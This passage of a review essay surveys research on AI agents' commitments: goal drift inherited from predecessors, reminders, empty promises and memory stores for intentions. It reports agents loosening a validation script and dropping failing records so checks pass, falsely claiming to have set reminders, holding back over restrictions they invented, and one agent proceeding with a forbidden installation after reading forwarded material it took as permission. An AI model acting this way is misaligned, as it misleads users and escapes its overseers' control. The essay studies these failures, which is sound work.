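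GPT-4o mini's history influenced the models even more when it included a completed temporary goal. After a history in which the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the other models identified the right goal and spent new money on suitable stocks, but didn't sell the unsuitable ones.

The scoring makes this failure look severe. At each quarter, with *R* invested in the right stocks, *W* in the wrong ones and *T* the total budget,

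drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*R* − *W*)/*T*.

Suppose an agent inherits $90 million in the wrong stocks and puts all of its new $10 million into the right ones. Its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 90)/100 = 0.9, although every purchase it made was correct. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agents had explicit instructions in the prompt to use their entire budget, including earlier investments. It could equally be goal neglect, since the agents carried out one requirement and omitted another. In one such run, Qwen3-235B called two stocks "prime candidates for sale" but did not sell them because it had no explicit order to do so.

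GPT-5-mini drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but it consistently kept to its goal when given the explicit sentence about earlier investments. Part of its apparent drift was therefore probably a misunderstanding of what the goal covered. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all with the added sentence.

It is unclear how far these results extend to other tasks. The pressure test used a single drifted history, and such histories can include news articles praising the fund's change of strategy, so a successor might have inferred that the owners approved. Menon and colleagues also tested agents that ordered patients in a simulated emergency room, with five runs per condition, and most models recovered from the inherited drift. However, the agents' assigned goal was to put insured patients first regardless of medical need, so agents that departed from it could have been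 objecting to it. The models in the trading experiments are no longer current, and newer ones may resist drift better.

### Handing work to another agent

A company might use a cheap model for routine copying and switch to a stronger one when something goes wrong. Menon and colleagues' results show that the stronger model may continue the cheap model's mistakes, even if it would not have made them on its own. If a stronger model takes over from the migration agent and reads 200 turns in which that agent excluded failing records, it may exclude the next failing record too.

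One response is to give the successor the user's instructions, the pending intentions and the state of the work, but leave out the predecessor's turns. The test in which Arike and colleagues cleared the conversation partly supports this, though it used only older models that were continuing their own work. As with compaction, the drawback is that the successor loses anything left out of the handover.

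A clean context also leaves the existing work unchanged. The loosened validation script is still on disk, just as the unsuitable stocks are still in the portfolio, and the successor may mistake the script for the user's own standard. The handover should therefore tell the successor to check existing work against the original goal and undo whatever doesn't fit. Researchers could test how much each measure helps by giving successors the same portfolio with the full history, a neutral summary or no history, with and without an instruction to review the portfolio.

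### An agent without its commitment store

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, argues that drift includes at least two separate failures. In "commitment drift", the intention is missing from later contexts. In "binding drift", the agent has the intention but connects it to the wrong object, for instance by validating the wrong table. Arjmandi built an agent to play puzzle-like video games. Ordinary code, rather than the language model, kept the agent's plan in a commitment store and checked each action's target. Arjmandi then switched off the commitment store.

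The agent never abandoned the plan when the store was on (a score of 0), but departed from it at essentially every scored step when the store was off (a score of 1.00). Binding error was 0 throughout.

The result comes from only five scored runs on one game. Arjmandi ran each version three times, but one of the runs without the store produced no plan to score. If the store had no effect, chance alone would still separate the two groups this cleanly one time in ten. The agent also completed no levels in any of the 52 runs of the wider study.

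The measure is a larger problem. To score the agent without its store, Arjmandi had the software work out the plan the full system would have made, but never showed it to the agent. An agent can hardly follow a plan it hasn't seen, so a score near 1.00 may be weak evidence that it would have abandoned a plan of its own. The binding score is also uninformative, because it stayed at 0 even when Arjmandi removed the part of the prompt meant to prevent binding errors, since code still checked the targets.

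The experiment shows that a plan held in code can keep an agent on task. But the plan was absent from the agent's context, so the failure in the experiment resembles an instruction lost in a summary more than goal drift.

### When "forgetting" is the wrong diagnosis

Several classifications of agent failures use "forgetting" for instructions that are still in the context. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures on long tasks into seven categories, including "memory limitation", which covers text that has dropped out of the context, and "catastrophic forgetting". In one example of catastrophic forgetting, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, and the agent later proposes deleting an index there during a clean-up step, while the ban is still in the history. Separating the two categories is useful, but the full definition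 of catastrophic forgetting also mentions limited context windows and poor retrieval, so the label can cover both lost and disregarded instructions.

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 recommends $349 headphones eight turns after the user set a $50 limit. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro departs from a required three-item list by adding a caveat, which the paper attributes to a tendency to append caveats. This second case looks like one aim displacing another. The paper includes a prompt that restates the rule, which may suit the first case better.

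If the rule is missing, restoring it can be enough, as Chen's tests of compaction showed. If the rule is present and the agent disregards it, the evidence for restating it is mixed:

- Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had models play customers with set goals, and measured how far their word choices diverged from those GPT-4.1 would have made. The divergence levelled off within about ten turns, and reminders of the goal lowered it. In some cases it rose again afterwards. The measure also counts differences in style, and ten turns are too few to show what happens over a week.
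- Kruthof had models return to the brief after the second and fourth turns. This reduced violations in some models but not in others.
- *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B followed fewer of its current constraints when it had to list them before answering. Its lists were correct only 0.3% of the time, so for a small model the restatement itself can introduce errors.
- In *MetaAct* (2026), stating a rule in the prompt left the violation rate at about 40% in a shopping simulation and at 70% in a science one. Code that blocked the forbidden actions prevented the violations.

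The content of a reminder seems to matter. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared ways to keep a model in an assigned character. Repeating the whole character description, or asking the model to reflect on it, slowed the drift by 22–38%. Instructions aimed at the particular lapse slowed it by 87%. Their better timing can't explain the whole difference, because one of the reflective reminders also came only after the model had begun to drift.

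A reminder is least likely to help when the agent has another instruction that seems to justify what it is doing. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged an order not to proceed with an installation. It later read some forwarded material, took an ambiguous message as permission and went ahead. The paper attributes this to a general instruction to be resourceful and improve the system, which outweighed the specific order. Repeating the order would have left that conflict in place. The user could have resolved it by stating which instruction took priority, or the scaffold could have blocked the installation.

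For the migration, "remember to make a correct copy" is probably too general, because the agent may treat the copy as correct once the check passes. "Do not exclude records to make validation pass" is safer because it names the specific lapse. Keeping the validation rules where the agent can't edit them would be safer still, because the agent would have to ask the user before loosening one.

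## Making, revising and closing commitments

An agent is sometimes right to give up an assigned aim. If the user calls off the migration on Wednesday, the agent should stop watching for the validation result and shouldn't write to Dana. But if it stops watching because it is busy repairing a table, it has failed to keep a commitment. Telling these cases apart requires a rule for when an agent may stop pursuing an intention.

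### When an agent may stop

Philosophers and computer scientists looked for such a rule long before language models existed. As *Proactive AI* (2026) recounts, Michael Bratman and colleagues treated plans as partial commitments, which save an agent from deciding everything afresh at every moment. A plan can only do this if the agent usually sticks to it, but an agent that never gives up a plan is no use either. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. They call a goal persistent if the agent keeps it until one of those conditions holds. For an agent *x* and a goal *p*, the basic definition is

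CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER *p*)).

In words, the agent has the goal that *p* will come true, believes that *p* isn't true yet, and won't drop the goal until it believes that *p* is true or never will be. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* adds a third ground for dropping the goal, which is that the reason for it no longer holds. The agent may therefore stop trying to tell Dana once it believes that it has told her, that it can never tell her, or that she no longer needs to know.

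The definition depends on what the agent believes, which makes it too lenient for an agent that works for somebody else. It allows an agent that mistakes a draft for a sent message to drop the goal, even though Dana has heard nothing. The reason for the goal is also the user's, so the agent can't decide on its own that it no longer applies. Under a stricter definition based on the facts, an agent would count as dropping a commitment if it stopped pursuing a pending intention while the action was still undone and possible, the user had not cancelled it, and its purpose still stood. An agent that stopped because of a mistaken belief would still have failed, though the belief would help explain why.

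"Never" is also a strict condition. If the message service is down for an hour, the agent can't write to Dana now, but it has no reason to give up.

An agent can keep a goal without acting on it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) discusses an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who showed that under the original theory a goal could come true without any action by the agent. The paper adds an assumption that agents do not put off their commitments forever. In practice, a deadline is more useful. If the agent still lists the shutdown as pending at 18:00 on Friday, it has missed the deadline even though it hasn't dropped the intention.

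### Replaced requests, lost cues and silent users

Suppose the user writes on Wednesday, "Tell Priya instead of Dana." This closes one intention and opens another with the same cue. An agent that only adds the new one will write to both people. If the user writes "Priya is taking over from Dana", it is less clear whether to drop Dana, who may need the result for the handover, so the agent should ask. *Proactive AI* describes a design that represents future messages explicitly and specifies what happens to each message when new events arrive and when the message comes due, so that the agent reconsiders waiting messages.

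A cue can also become impossible, which is a good reason to give up the particular plan but not its purpose. If the user replaces the automatic validation with an auditor's check, the validation service will never report a pass, so the agent can't carry out the literal instruction. But Dana still needs to know when she can rely on the new records, which was the purpose of the instruction. The agent should propose the auditor's approval as the new cue, or at least tell the user that the old one can no longer occur.

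The hardest case may be a user who seems to have forgotten. Suppose two weeks pass and the user has neither confirmed the deletions nor mentioned them. Silence meets none of the conditions, so the ban stays in force. The user may well be silent because they are relying on the agent to remember. Asking once takes little effort, but if the agent guesses that the user no longer cares, the company could lose its records. Some intentions do lapse by themselves, such as a request to remind the user of something before Tuesday's meeting, which no longer matters once the meeting is over.

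### Picking up intentions from conversation

The user gave the instruction about Dana explicitly, but people also mention plans in passing, often to someone else, and an assistant that tracks their plans has to recognize these new intentions. In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this by having models maintain a user's timetable from instant messages. At each step, the model received the latest messages and could insert, update or delete an event, or do nothing. A language model wrote the 1,249 chats, in which people propose events, negotiate times and places, and sometimes cancel, amid irrelevant chatter.

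The models often changed the timetable when they didn't need to. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 96.5% of the steps that required no change, but it missed only 21.9% of the steps that required one. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of needless changes, at 24.0%. It got every detail right for 57.3% of events and got 26.7% of whole timetables right. People got 94.4% of events and 90.5% of timetables right, and never made a needless change.

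The timetable score is strict because one wrong location makes the whole timetable count as wrong. If a model gets each event right 57.3% of the time, independently, it will get both events right in 33% of two-event timetables and all three right in 19% of three-event timetables. GPT-5.1's result is about what we would expect for timetables of two or three events if combining events added no difficulty.

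Cancellations were a particular problem, because people often express them indirectly. Only 38.4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's deletions were correct. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was correct in 97.1% of its deletions but missed more than half of the cancellations, so it left many cancelled events on the timetable. In one example, a user named Jerry says he will no longer attend an activity. The model should delete the event from Jerry's timetable, but it often just removed his name from the list of participants.

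Changing the prompt reduced both needless and missed changes. When Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 first consider whether any response was necessary, its rate of needless changes fell by more than half. They also tested GPT-5.1 on a small set of cases it had got wrong, in which the chat only implied a change. Adding an explicit request to update the event raised the share of required changes it made from 56% to 88%. *TriggerBench* found a similar gain when the user asked outright for a reminder. The models in *PROEVENT* are no longer current, and its chats are tidier than real ones, so the scores are at best a rough guide to how today's assistants would handle a real inbox.

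### Promises that nothing can keep

An agent also takes on commitments when it makes promises. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied promises that the agent already has no way to keep when it makes them. For example, a chatbot says, "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it has no scheduler and won't run again until the user writes. The user leaves believing that a reminder is set. In the theory of intention, an agent can intend only what it believes is possible, so an agent that understood its own deployment could not sincerely make this promise.

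The researchers counted three kinds of failure. An empty commitment is a promise that no tool or later run could carry out. In a false claim, the agent says it has done something, such as setting a reminder, without having made the necessary tool call. In an unanchored promise, the agent promises an action and has a suitable tool for it but doesn't call it.

Researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and memory across conversations. Each model answered every request in five deployments. One deployment had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three had the basic tools plus one more ability: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing work to a human team. In half the trials, the system prompt also stated when the agent would run and what it could remember.

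With no tools and no such statement, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed less often, in 4.4% of its replies, mostly because it admitted that it couldn't do what the user asked. Sol also judged every reply in the study, including its own.

The 45.9% depends heavily on the choice of requests. About half came from templates, which the researchers used to fill out categories that were rare in real data. Across the models' two roles, general assistant and customer-support agent, the failure rate was 51.7% on the templates, 26.2% on commands people had given to voice assistants and 12.0% on customer-support requests. The models failed most often on requests to remember something for next time, at 82.0%. The judge also tended to mark failures where human annotators found none. After adjusting for this, Tang and colleagues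 put the overall failure rate for the open models at no less than 31.5%.

A scheduler reduced the open models' failure rate to 14.8%, which includes requests that a scheduler can't serve. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduling call came without one. Tang and colleagues conclude that unanchored promises remain in every model, but with a scheduler, Google's Gemma 4 12B made none, and Sol's rate of 1.2% is consistent with zero.

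They then compared three remedies. The figures are changes in percentage points from the same models without the remedy:

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Refusals of feasible requests, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State when the agent runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add rules, such as never to promise an action it hasn't scheduled | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
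| Check each reply and have the model rewrite the failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling a model that it won't run tomorrow evidently makes its replies more honest, but doesn't make it use the scheduler. Rewriting the replies appears to work best, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting also adds no tool calls, so "I'll remind you at nine" becomes an admission that no reminder exists, and the user still has to set one.

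The migration agent would make an empty commitment if it told the user "I'll message Dana as soon as validation passes" and ended its turn when nothing was set to resume it once the result came in. The operator could catch this without waiting to see whether Dana gets a message. A faulty commitment is harder to catch when the agent has made a tool call to back it up. The study checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

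### Following through over simulated weeks

An agent may fail to keep a commitment even when it is able to. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on eight simulated lives of 60 days each. Each life contained 24 problems, such as an insurer demanding a premium that the user had already paid. The agents had general responsibility for the user's affairs but no list of problems. They had to find each problem in the records, gather the evidence, contact the right people, get any permission they needed, and act before a deadline. Five of the systems started a new conversation every day and carried forward their saved notes, the conditions they had chosen to watch for, and earlier feedback. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ran in Codex.

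Over three runs, each system faced 576 problems:

| System | Identified the problem in time, with evidence | Took a suitable action | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra in Codex | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

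Astra and DeepSeek identified about the same number of problems, but Astra acted on more of them. Astra ran in a different scaffold, which may explain part of the difference.

These success rates do not measure dropped commitments, because an agent can't drop an intention it never formed. An agent that overlooks the insurer's demand has failed to notice a problem. One that notices it, decides to write to the insurer and never does so has dropped a commitment. The researchers' diagnosis of 1,936 failures helps to separate the two:

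- In 30.2%, the agent never obtained the necessary facts, or didn't combine or retain them.
- In 21.3%, it failed to take or adjust an action that was open to it.
- In 18.9%, it held back because of a restriction that it had invented.
- In 8.4%, it misjudged the state of the matter or carried out an action wrongly.
- In the remaining 21.3%, the records didn't establish a cause.

The test's limits partly explain the first group. Agents could inspect only 46 records directly in 60 days, and all five systems with daily resets had used up this allowance by day 39. They could still obtain new facts by comparing two records, but most seldom did so for problems that arose late.

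The second and third groups come closest to dropped commitments. In one run, Gemini identified that a food business had an inspection and a pickup at overlapping times. It tried to ask about the conflict on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. It never asked later, even though the contact was available again by day 15, the relevant facts were still in the agent's input, and it had a week left.

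Qwen made a similar mistake in a saved note. On day 19, the simulation rejected its request for a rent review because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, though nothing in the rejection indicated that one was needed, and saved a note to retry "after a companion entry". On day 24, it reported that it was not retrying because no such entry had arrived. Saved notes usually help an agent keep an intention, but this one preserved a false reason for waiting.

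A follow-up experiment tested how much such a note matters. The researchers gave Qwen3-Max a false note forbidding contact with the people concerned, at one point in each of six simulated lives, and ran each case ten times. The model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the false note, 8 of 60 with a reworded version of it, and 60 of 60 with a corrected one. When the rules did forbid contact, it never made any. The model was therefore following its notes. The experiment can't show how often agents write false notes, because the researchers supplied this one.

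Reminders had less effect. At two points where an agent had stalled, the researchers told it to check for follow-ups, retries and other permitted approaches. At each point, this reminder restarted work in one of three attempts, while a vaguer reminder never did. Only one of the two restarts met its deadline. Agents did much better when a reply explained how to correct or complete a request. The five systems sent the follow-up in all 225 such cases with enough time left, and 200 of those cases ended in success. Agents seem to follow up much more reliably on a specific instruction than when they have to notice for themselves that an obstacle has gone.

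An agent can also keep a matter open indefinitely without advancing it, as in Singh's objection. Qwen made 4,504 more tool calls than Fable, and 1,967 of those recorded risks or set conditions to watch for. Qwen solved 206 problems and Fable solved 208.

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, also tests assistants over simulated weeks. Its 200 tasks have a median length of 29 days and cover matters such as family trips and rental disputes. Agents aren't notified of some changes, so an agent must recheck a booking to learn, for example, that a flight is late. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, averaged 32.5 points out of 100. Every model did worse towards the end of the timeline. Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks on individual stages in the first third and 37.7% in the last third.

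That decline is consistent with intention decay but may have other causes. Later stages build on earlier ones, so an agent can lose points several times for one early mistake, and nobody has shown that the early and late checks are equally hard. A task's length in days also had almost no correlation with its score (0.02). Some failed checks may not reflect forgotten commitments, because agents often wrote something down but not the specific linked records that the scoring required.

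### Putting a finished intention away

Once an agent has done what it intended to do, it has to drop the intention. People seem to do this partly by making the completed intention less accessible in memory. They usually respond faster to words about actions they still have to perform than to neutral words. Marsh, Hicks and Bink (1998) found that this effect reversed once participants had performed all the actions, but not when they had performed only some of them.

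People sometimes fail to deactivate an intention they no longer need. Scullin, Bugg and McDaniel (2012) had younger and older adults press a key whenever they saw certain words, then told them that this task was over. When the words reappeared in a later task, some participants pressed the key again, older adults more often than younger ones. Psychologists call this a commission error, which outside the laboratory could mean taking a second dose of medicine. Bugg and Scullin (2013) found that people made more such errors if they had never had a chance to carry out the intention before it was cancelled, so cancelled intentions may be harder to deactivate than completed ones.

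Agents also repeat finished actions. *OptionWorld* recorded 106 attempts by its five systems with daily resets to repeat an operation after the simulation had accepted it as complete. These attempts occurred in 69 of 2,880 problems. Gemini accounted for 59 of the 69, about a tenth of the problems it faced. In one run, it carried out an action on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, then tried to use the same authorisation again on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulation rejected every repeat, but an ordinary message service would have sent the same message four times. Because 40 of the 69 problems still counted as successes, the main scores don't show how often agents repeat finished actions.

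The behaviour resembles a commission error, but the cause is probably different. In people, the cue brings back an action that they know they have finished with. When an agent completes an action, nothing fades or is suppressed. The action is marked as done only by more text, such as a confirmation, and if the agent overlooks that text or loses it in a summary, the intention becomes pending again. Older agent languages work the same way by design. In *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent that no longer believes it has achieved something adopts it as a goal again.

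Unwanted repeats are harder to screen out because some repeats are legitimate. Singh noticed that under Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, an agent could not intend the same action twice in a row, because it can't aim to have done what it believes it has just done. Yet a lumberjack does intend the second stroke of the axe. Creel and colleagues answer that each stroke has a different intended outcome, a deeper cut. The intended outcome also determines whether an agent should message Dana twice. Suppose validation passes on Thursday, the agent writes to her, and a small repair on Friday leads to a second pass. The agent has finished if the purpose was to tell her that she could start using the records, but it should write again if she needs to know that the repaired records have passed. An agent that has noted only "message Dana when validation passes" can't tell whether to write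 again.

There is less evidence on cancelled intentions. The missed deletions in *PROEVENT* would leave cancelled events on an assistant's timetable, but the test did not check whether the assistant would then remind people about them. *PM-Bench* includes cancelled and rescheduled tasks, and *TriggerBench* has cases in which the user has already dealt with the problem, where the most proactive models often gave a reminder anyway. None of these tests compares completed and cancelled tasks using the same cue. An experimenter could give an agent an instruction, let it finish the task in some runs and cancel it in others, then present the cue again. Half of the runs should keep the confirmation or cancellation in the context, and half should replace it with a summary that leaves it out. If the agent acts on the cue again even with the record in context, the error would be closer to a human commission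 error, while if it does so only when the record is left out, that would suggest the missing record is the cause.

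## Memory systems built to hold intentions

People seldom rely on memory alone for an important errand. They decide in advance when they will do it, set an alarm, or arrange for it to happen without them. Agent designers have begun to build equivalents of these aids.

### If-then plans and reminders

In 1999 the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer described plans that tie an action to a particular situation, such as "If I sit down to breakfast, I will take my pill." According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, such plans make the situation easier to notice and strengthen its link with the action. The paper cites a pooled estimate by Gollwitzer and Sheeran that if-then plans improve goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. The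 effect on objectively measured health behaviour was smaller (0.14 to 0.37). *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an effect of 0.31 across 42 studies. These figures cover many kinds of goal, and people may miss a goal for reasons other than forgetting.

External reminders can greatly reduce forgetting. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box, except for a few that belong at another edge. People can either remember the exceptions or create reminders by moving those circles next to the correct edge at the start. In one experiment, people forgot about 45% of the exceptions when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

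*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* found that people set more reminders when they have more to remember or expect interruptions. They also tend to use reminders when relying on memory would earn them more. Someone who remembers 55% of the items and earns 10 points for each one averages 5.5 points per item, so a reminder that guarantees success is worth using if it lowers the reward to 6 points, but not if it lowers it to 5. Participants overused reminders partly because they underestimated their memory and partly to avoid effort. An agent can write a note with almost no effort, but each note it later receives gives it another chance to act too early.

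In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked 152 students to send an email two days later at 7 p.m. Only 37% of those relying on memory sent it within 15 minutes of that time, compared with 84% of those who set a reminder. Another group delegated the task fully by scheduling the email to send itself, and 92% of those emails went out on time. The difference between 84% and 92% could be due to chance. The four failures among the 51 scheduled emails were possibly due to setup mistakes or system faults.

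### What a store built for recall leaves out

A memory system that fetches notes by similarity might store the note "Dana wants to know when validation passes" but still be of little use, because nothing checks whether validation has passed. The note also has no status, such as pending or done, so if the agent finds it on Friday, the agent can't tell whether it already wrote to Dana on Thursday.

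A store for intentions also needs a rule for closing them. In *OfficeTown* (2026), a simulated workplace staffed by agents, a commitment record lists what an agent owes and to whom. Clearing a reminder about a report does not mark the report as delivered, so an agent cannot drop a commitment just by dismissing a notification. *Always-On Agents* notes that research on agent memory mostly tests whether an agent remembers a task, and rarely tests whether a cancelled task stops influencing what the agent does.

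### The Prospective Intention Store

Zhao and Wu published the Prospective Intention Store in September 2026. Each record in it has three fields:

*I* = (φ, α, σ)

Here φ is the trigger, α is the action and σ is the status, which is pending, done or cancelled. An action is due if its record is pending and the current evidence satisfies its trigger. To find the due actions, the system goes through four steps each time new information arrives:

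1. **Form.** The model picks out any new commitment and supplies the trigger and action. Code saves the record as pending.
2. **Revise.** The model judges whether the new information changes a pending record. It can reschedule the intention by replacing the trigger, override it by replacing the action, or cancel it. Code makes the change.
3. **Filter.** Code sets aside records that can't be due, such as finished ones. It keeps those whose trigger depends on a source the agent has not yet checked.
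4. **Decide.** The model can ask to check those sources, then chooses the due actions. Code marks their records as done.

The model therefore interprets language, and code does the bookkeeping. Code also compares clock times, while the model judges whether an event has happened. Suppose that on Wednesday the user postpones the message to Dana:

| When | What happens | What the system does | Record afterwards |
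|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The user asks for a message to Dana when validation passes | Form creates a record | Validation passes → message Dana; pending |
| Wednesday | The user writes, "Wait for the second validation run" | Revise replaces the trigger | Second run passes → message Dana; pending |
| Thursday | The first run passes | Decide finds that the trigger is not satisfied | No change |
| Friday, 10:00 | The model asks to check the status page, which shows that the second run has passed | Decide chooses the message | Second run passes → message Dana; done |
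| Friday, 14:00 | Another run passes | Filter sets the finished record aside | No change |

The record survives context compaction because it is stored outside the conversation, and its status keeps the agent from sending a second message on Friday afternoon. But if the model misreads Wednesday's instruction, it replaces the correct trigger with a wrong one. The published rule also marks an intention as done as soon as the agent chooses the action, so a failed delivery could go unnoticed unless the scaffold checks for it.

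Filter matches time-based intentions to exact clock times, which works in *PM-Bench* because every timed task falls exactly on a step. If the migration agent's turns start at 16:58 and 17:03, an exact match for 17:00 never occurs. Filter would have to treat the shutdown as due at or after 17:00. "Delete nothing until I confirm" also doesn't fit the record well, because it forbids an action until a trigger occurs instead of requesting an action.

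### Large gains on one simulated week

Zhao and Wu tested the store on *PM-Bench* with DeepSeek-Chat, Google's small Gemma-E2B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The table gives Set-F1 and the number of missed tasks among the nine whose instructions changed:

| Model | No store | Best of six retrieval systems | Intention store | Changed tasks missed, no store | Changed tasks missed, intention store |
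|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 58.3% | 82.9% | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | 66.2% | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 52.5% | 57.2% | 5 | 5 |

The counts in this paragraph are calculated from the published rates. DeepSeek-Chat took about 44 of the 81 actions on time without the store and 63 with it, while its false alarms rose only from 5 to 7. Gemma went from about 2 actions on time to 46. Qwen3.5-4B took about 22 more actions on time but made roughly 16 more false alarms, so the store did not make every model more selective.

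The store also adds time and tokens. With it, DeepSeek-Chat took 16.4 minutes to get through the simulated week, up from 1.3 minutes, and its main prompts used 2.08 million tokens, up from 0.82 million. The token count excludes the separate calls in which a model judges the intentions, which the store relies on heavily.

### Choosing the action only when it is due

Bei and colleagues published a different design, PRO-MEMORY, in November. Its records contain an objective, an optional condition, a note of whether the intention applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it, but no action. For Dana, the objective would be that she learns the result. When the result arrived, the agent would decide how to tell her, and it could send an email if the message service were down.

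PRO-MEMORY also keeps the original instruction when the user changes it. It attaches the new message to the same record as further evidence, and the model reads both messages before deciding what to do. The model can then correct an earlier misreading, but it has to interpret the change again each time.

At each step, the system selects up to eight pending intentions and has the model compare the saved evidence with what has just happened. The model can act, wait, ask for a missing fact, or judge that someone has already met the objective or withdrawn it. The message that creates an intention can't serve as the earlier evidence for acting on it, which prevents the system from treating "tell Dana when validation passes" as evidence that validation has passed.

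The agent can also propose its own actions, and a final review can hold back proposals from either source. The system retires a one-time intention once the agent issues an action for it. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that issuing an action doesn't mean the user's goal has been achieved.

They tested PRO-MEMORY on *PM-Bench* and on ProactiveBench, which contains 233 events from people's coding and writing sessions. After each event in ProactiveBench, the agent either offers help or stays silent, and a separate model accepts or rejects its choice. The table gives F1 for each test, with the "best alternative" being the highest-scoring other set-up:

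| Model | PM-Bench, no memory | PM-Bench, best alternative | PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY | ProactiveBench, no memory | ProactiveBench, best alternative | ProactiveBench, PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% | 17.2% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% | 55.8% | 74.9% | 75.4% |
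| Kimi-K2.5 | 51.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% | 47.2% | 66.3% | 76.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% |

Sonnet's large F1 gain on ProactiveBench overstates its improvement, because PRO-MEMORY mainly made it offer help more often. The published rates imply that Sonnet made 24 offers without memory, of which the judge accepted 8, and 171 with PRO-MEMORY, of which the judge accepted 104. Rejected offers therefore rose from 16 to 67. Of Sonnet's 233 choices to offer help or stay silent, the judge approved of 156 without memory and 159 with it. F1 still rose sharply because it does not count correct decisions to stay silent.

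### Which parts of PRO-MEMORY matter

Bei and colleagues tested the system on *PM-Bench* with one part switched off at a time. When they discarded pending intentions at each new event, Sonnet's score fell by 2.2 points and Haiku's by 1.9. These losses are small for a system built to hold intentions, probably because the agent could still see earlier instructions in its context and the menu listed the possible actions. The test may therefore be weak evidence about jobs in which compaction has removed the instructions.

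Replacing the links to evidence with the same amount of recent text had a larger effect: it lowered Haiku's score by 8.5 points and more than doubled its false alarm rate. Without retirement, false alarms rose for both models.

Another system in the comparison, RWM, uses a separate memory agent that watches the work and decides when to give a reminder. Across the five models, it averaged 69.5% on *PM-Bench*, compared with 47.9% for no memory and 73.2% for PRO-MEMORY. RWM thus achieved about 85% of PRO-MEMORY's improvement without explicitly tracking intentions, their conditions or their status. Much of the benefit may come from a second look at the situation before acting.

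### Feedback from the test itself

PRO-MEMORY has an optional "experience memory" that learns guidance from finished episodes. On *PM-Bench*, an episode is one simulated day, so the system can receive the evaluator's feedback on Monday's decisions before it begins Tuesday. The other systems don't receive this feedback. The guidance therefore draws on the test material, but not on the answers for later days.

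The system is also narrow. It chooses from four kinds of general check, such as whether the evidence satisfies the trigger, and retrieves at most two at a time. It can't store a specific intention such as "take the antibiotic at breakfast", but it could still learn how cautious an agent must be to score well on this particular test.

Bei and colleagues ran three models repeatedly with and without the feedback. On PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY led the strongest alternative by an average of 3.9 points with the feedback and 1.9 without it, so about half of the lead depended on feedback that the alternatives lacked. On ProactiveBench, the feedback made almost no difference.

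The main results use the feedback on both tests for the two Claude models, but only on ProactiveBench for the other three models. Bei and colleagues do not explain this choice, which would favour their system if they made it after seeing the scores. PRO-MEMORY still leads in the results without feedback, which are the fairer comparison.

### Moving a due instruction up the search results

Groff proposes a smaller change to existing memory systems. A separate ledger lists open commitments, each with a date or trigger and links to the relevant notes. When a commitment comes due, the search raises the score of its notes:

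score = similarity × (1 + *W* × *b*)

The value of *b* is 1 if a note belongs to a due, unresolved commitment and 0 otherwise. *W* sets the size of the boost and is normally 0.3. If the instruction about Dana has a similarity of 0.40 to the latest message, its score rises to 0.40 × 1.3 = 0.52. This puts the instruction above an unrelated note with a similarity of 0.48 but below one with 0.55.

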